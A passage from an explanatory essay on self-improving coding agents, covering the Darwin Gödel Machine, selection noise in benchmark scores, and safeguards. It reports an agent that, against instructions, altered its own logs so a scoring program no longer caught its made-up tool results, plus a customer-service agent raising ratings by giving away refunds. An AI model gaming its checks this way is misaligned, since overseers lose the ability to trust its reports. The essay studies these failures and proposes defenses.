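$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{rewrite now}]>\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{keep searching}]$$

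where $U$ is the utility it will go on to achieve. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. This is close to a value-of-computation rule, with a proof in place of an estimate.

Such a proof depends on its assumptions, so a machine with a wrong description of its environment can prove that a harmful change is beneficial. The bigger difficulty is finding a proof at all. To prove that a new search tool would help the coding agent, the machine would have to work out how a language model with billions of weights would behave when using it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions.

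### Testing changes instead

Later systems replaced the proof with a test. *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program that improves other programs. This improver uses a language model to write several new versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers did better on average, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse.

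The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the idea to a whole coding agent. It starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants by repeating four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose one new feature and add it to a copy of its code.
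3. Test the new agent on a few tasks, then on more if it does well. On SWE-bench, this meant 10 tasks, then 50 more, then another 140 for the strongest agents.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step lets the search recover from a change that lowers the score at first but makes a better change possible later. The score dipped this way twice in the line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench agent. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, progress suffered because one bad change made later improvements harder. When they kept the archive but had the original agent make every change, progress soon slowed.

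The language models stayed fixed, so all the improvement came from the harness. The first three rows of the table below give the main results, and the rest are from tests of whether the improvements carry over to a different model or benchmark.

| Test | Initial agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
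| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent the search had selected on Polyglot, which suggests that many of the improvements are general. One improvement let the agent replace a few lines of a file, while the original agent could only overwrite the whole file. Others had the agent make several attempts and use a model to choose the best. Selecting from several attempts involves decisions about effort and checking, so the DGM rewrote part of the agent's thinking plan as well as its tools.

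However, the DGM's starting agent was deliberately basic, while Claude Code and Codex already had good editing tools. Repeated attempts also use more computation, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that choosing among independent attempts can raise scores without an evolved harness. The DGM's gains may therefore be weaker evidence of how far an already good agent could improve itself.

The DGM also can't change how it chooses parents and keeps the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, which can modify its own procedure for making modifications. The top level can still be a fixed rule, which stops the regress of planners. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, since a good coder isn't necessarily good at producing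 better coders. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds experience sharing between agents. All of these systems still depend on tests to identify which changes helped.

### How a score can rise by luck

Testing many changes and keeping the best score can produce apparent progress even when no change helps. Suppose the coding agent fixes half of all bugs. The system tries 80 changes to its harness, all of them useless, and tests each version on 50 bugs. Every version still has a 50% chance of fixing each bug, so the average score is 25 out of 50. By luck, some versions will score 28 and others 22. The standard deviation is

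$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 7.1\ \text{percentage points}$$

Suppose a system tests 80 versions of an agent's strategy on 50 bugs each, and every version has a 50% chance of fixing any given bug. The system keeps the version with the highest score, which on average is about 33.5 out of 50, or 67%. The recorded score has risen by 17 points, but the agent is no better at fixing bugs.

The table shows how the average best score depends on the number of useless changes and the test size. The true success rate is always 50%.

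| Useless changes tried | Test of 50 bugs | Test of 200 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% |
| 80 | 67% | 59% |

This overestimate grows as the search tries more versions and shrinks as the test includes more bugs. Real tests are usually less noisy than one where every bug is a coin toss, because an agent will solve some bugs every time and others never. But even if only 18 of the 50 bugs were coin tosses and the rest always turned out the same way, the best of 80 versions would score 10 points too high on average.

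A lucky score can also block real progress. Suppose the record is 33 out of 50, and the next change raises the agent's true success rate from 50% to 55%. The new version has about a 4% chance of beating the record, so a system that keeps only the highest scorer would almost certainly discard the improvement. The DGM's archive reduces this danger because lower-scoring agents stay available.

The DGM's results show a drop of the kind that noisy selection produces. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection and 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The initial agent scored almost the same on both, so the 50 tasks weren't easier in general. Since the whole benchmark includes those 50 tasks, the best agent probably scored below 30.7% on the others. Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the drop to selection, and with only 50 tasks, a gap of 7 points could have another cause.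 Most of the improvement remained, since 30.7% is more than double the initial agent's score.

### Improving the score without doing the task

A larger test doesn't help if the system can influence the result. In a separate experiment, the DGM tried to stop its agents from making up the results of tools they hadn't used. A program checked each agent's log for made-up results and scored the agent accordingly. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications, but it was still making up results. Against its instructions, it had changed what went into the log so that the scoring program no longer detected them. The system therefore ranked it above another agent that had made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2.

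The agents couldn't see the scoring program while they modified themselves. Jenny Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the program. But hiding it didn't prevent the cheating, because the agent still controlled the log that the program read.

The customer-service agent's refunds are a milder version of the same failure. The ratings were real, but the agent could raise them by giving away the company's money. Neither system has to intend to cheat. If enough versions try enough changes, some changes will raise the score in a way nobody wanted, and selection will keep them.

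### Limiting the damage

These failures have four main causes: weak feedback, detail lost in rewriting, errors stored as lessons, and tests that the system can influence. No single remedy addresses all four.

Small edits have the clearest experimental support, but they mainly prevent the loss of detail. They also preserve wrong lessons, and a playbook that only grows will eventually contain contradictory entries. ACE's counts of helpful and harmful uses could identify bad entries, but the model makes those judgements, so they are least reliable when feedback is weak.

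Held-out tests, which play no part in the search, reveal lucky scores. In the example above, the 67% version would average 50% on 50 new bugs. But these tests require many tasks. With about 800 separate bugs for each version, a real improvement from 50% to 55% would be only two standard errors, roughly the least that would usually count as evidence. Testing both versions on the same bugs can reduce the number needed. A single DGM run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks with far smaller tests. If a system repeatedly uses the same held-out tasks to choose between versions, those tasks become part of the selection. New tasks also don't reveal a false result if the agent produces the evidence in the same misleading way.

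Version history makes it possible to undo a mistake, but a person or program has to detect it first. A simple program could have caught the AppWorld collapse by rejecting any rewrite that deleted most of the notes, and the system could have continued with the previous version. The customer-service agent's ratings didn't reveal its bad habit, because the habit raised them. When a system learns by changing its weights, a developer can restore an old copy but can't remove one bad lesson and keep the rest.

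Outside review can catch problems that the score doesn't reveal. The DGM researchers could tell that the perfect score was false because they could read the modification that produced it. Reading every change is slow, so a reviewer could concentrate on those that affect logs, tests or permissions. Another model can do some of the reviewing, but Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to be careful has limits. They made 371 test samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. The best model rejected 7.3% of the samples without a warning and 69.0% when told to assess safety first, which still let through almost a third.

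The harness can keep the evidence out of the coding agent's control by running tests the agent can't edit and by recording every command itself in a log the agent can't change. The agent could then rewrite its notes, tools and workflow, but not the record of whether they worked. Somebody would still have to make sure the tests include a column with no entries.
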